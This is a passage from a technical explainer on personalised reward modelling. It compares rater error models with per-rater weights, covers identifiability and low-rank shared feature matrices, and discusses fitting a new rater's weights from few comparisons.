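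Treating a rater's different preferences as errors can leave that rater with too little influence. Suppose half of the comparisons made by the person who dislikes detail concern detail and half concern accuracy. They choose the answer with the higher shared score about 54% of the time, compared with 92% for someone who has the shared weights. An error model would match this with an error rate of about 0.46. At that rate their choices carry almost no information about the shared reward, so the model would give them almost no weight, even on accuracy, where they are as reliable as anyone.

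Per-rater weights have the opposite weakness, since they treat consistent misreadings as taste. They can represent random mistakes only by shrinking all of a rater's weights, which looks the same as having weak preferences. A model could give each rater both weights and an error rate, but it would need more comparisons from each rater.

The weights also have an identifiability problem like that of the confusion matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing the features by $Q\varphi$ and the weights by $(Q^{-1})^{\top} w_r$ leaves every score, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. If the features are learned, a user therefore cannot infer from a single negative weight that a labeller "dislikes detail".

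Chen and colleagues use the same kind of formula to make their adapters more distinct. In each comparison, a person's own label and explanation win over another labeller's response to the same sentence pair. The losing response is less typical of that person, but not an error. On the inference data, this raised the classifier's confidence in the intended person from 0.845 to 0.867 for Qwen3 and from 0.909 to 0.924 for Llama 3.2, but did not make the predicted labels more accurate.

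### Learning a new rater's weights

A language model typically supplies thousands of features for each answer, too many for one rater's comparisons. The solution is to learn a few combinations of them that matter to people in general. Let $h$ be the 4,096 features of an answer and $U$ a shared matrix that reduces them to eight:

$$R_r(A) = w_r \cdot U h(A)$$

For 1,000 raters, separate heads on all the features would have about 4.1 million weights. The reduced model has 40,768, with 32,768 in the shared matrix and 8,000 for the raters. Its table of scores, with a row for each rater and a column for each answer, has low rank because every row is a weighted sum of the same eight rows.

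*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses reward features to represent individual preferences, and *LoRe* (2025) uses a low-rank decomposition of people's reward functions to personalise language models. *LoRe* reports that its method predicted preferences more accurately and adapted better to new users than the baselines did, and that it remained effective as the number of users grew.

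Adapting to a new rater means keeping the shared matrix fixed and fitting only the eight weights, which is a small logistic regression. A few comparisons can show the direction of a strong taste. A rater with a weight of 2 on detail who compares five pairs of answers, each pair differing by one unit of detail, has an almost 99% chance of choosing the more detailed answer at least three times. Estimating the size of the weight takes more comparisons. After 40 of them, its standard error is still about 0.5.

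The shared features limit which tastes the model can represent in a new rater. Two training raters can reveal at most two separate reward functions, however many comparisons they make. If everyone in the training data felt the same about humour, nothing in training would push the model to represent humour separately from the other things they like. No choice of weights could then represent a new rater who likes everything the others do except humour.

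The choice of comparisons also matters, because a labeller's preference between two equally detailed answers doesn't show whether they like detail. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn one person's preferences. It uses the same linear reward, summed over the states the robot passes through. After the person has taught the robot, some features remain underspecified, meaning that the teaching data don't determine how much they matter. The method uses information about which features are underspecified to correct the robot's initial estimate of the weights, and to direct the person's attention to those features when the robot asks for a preference.
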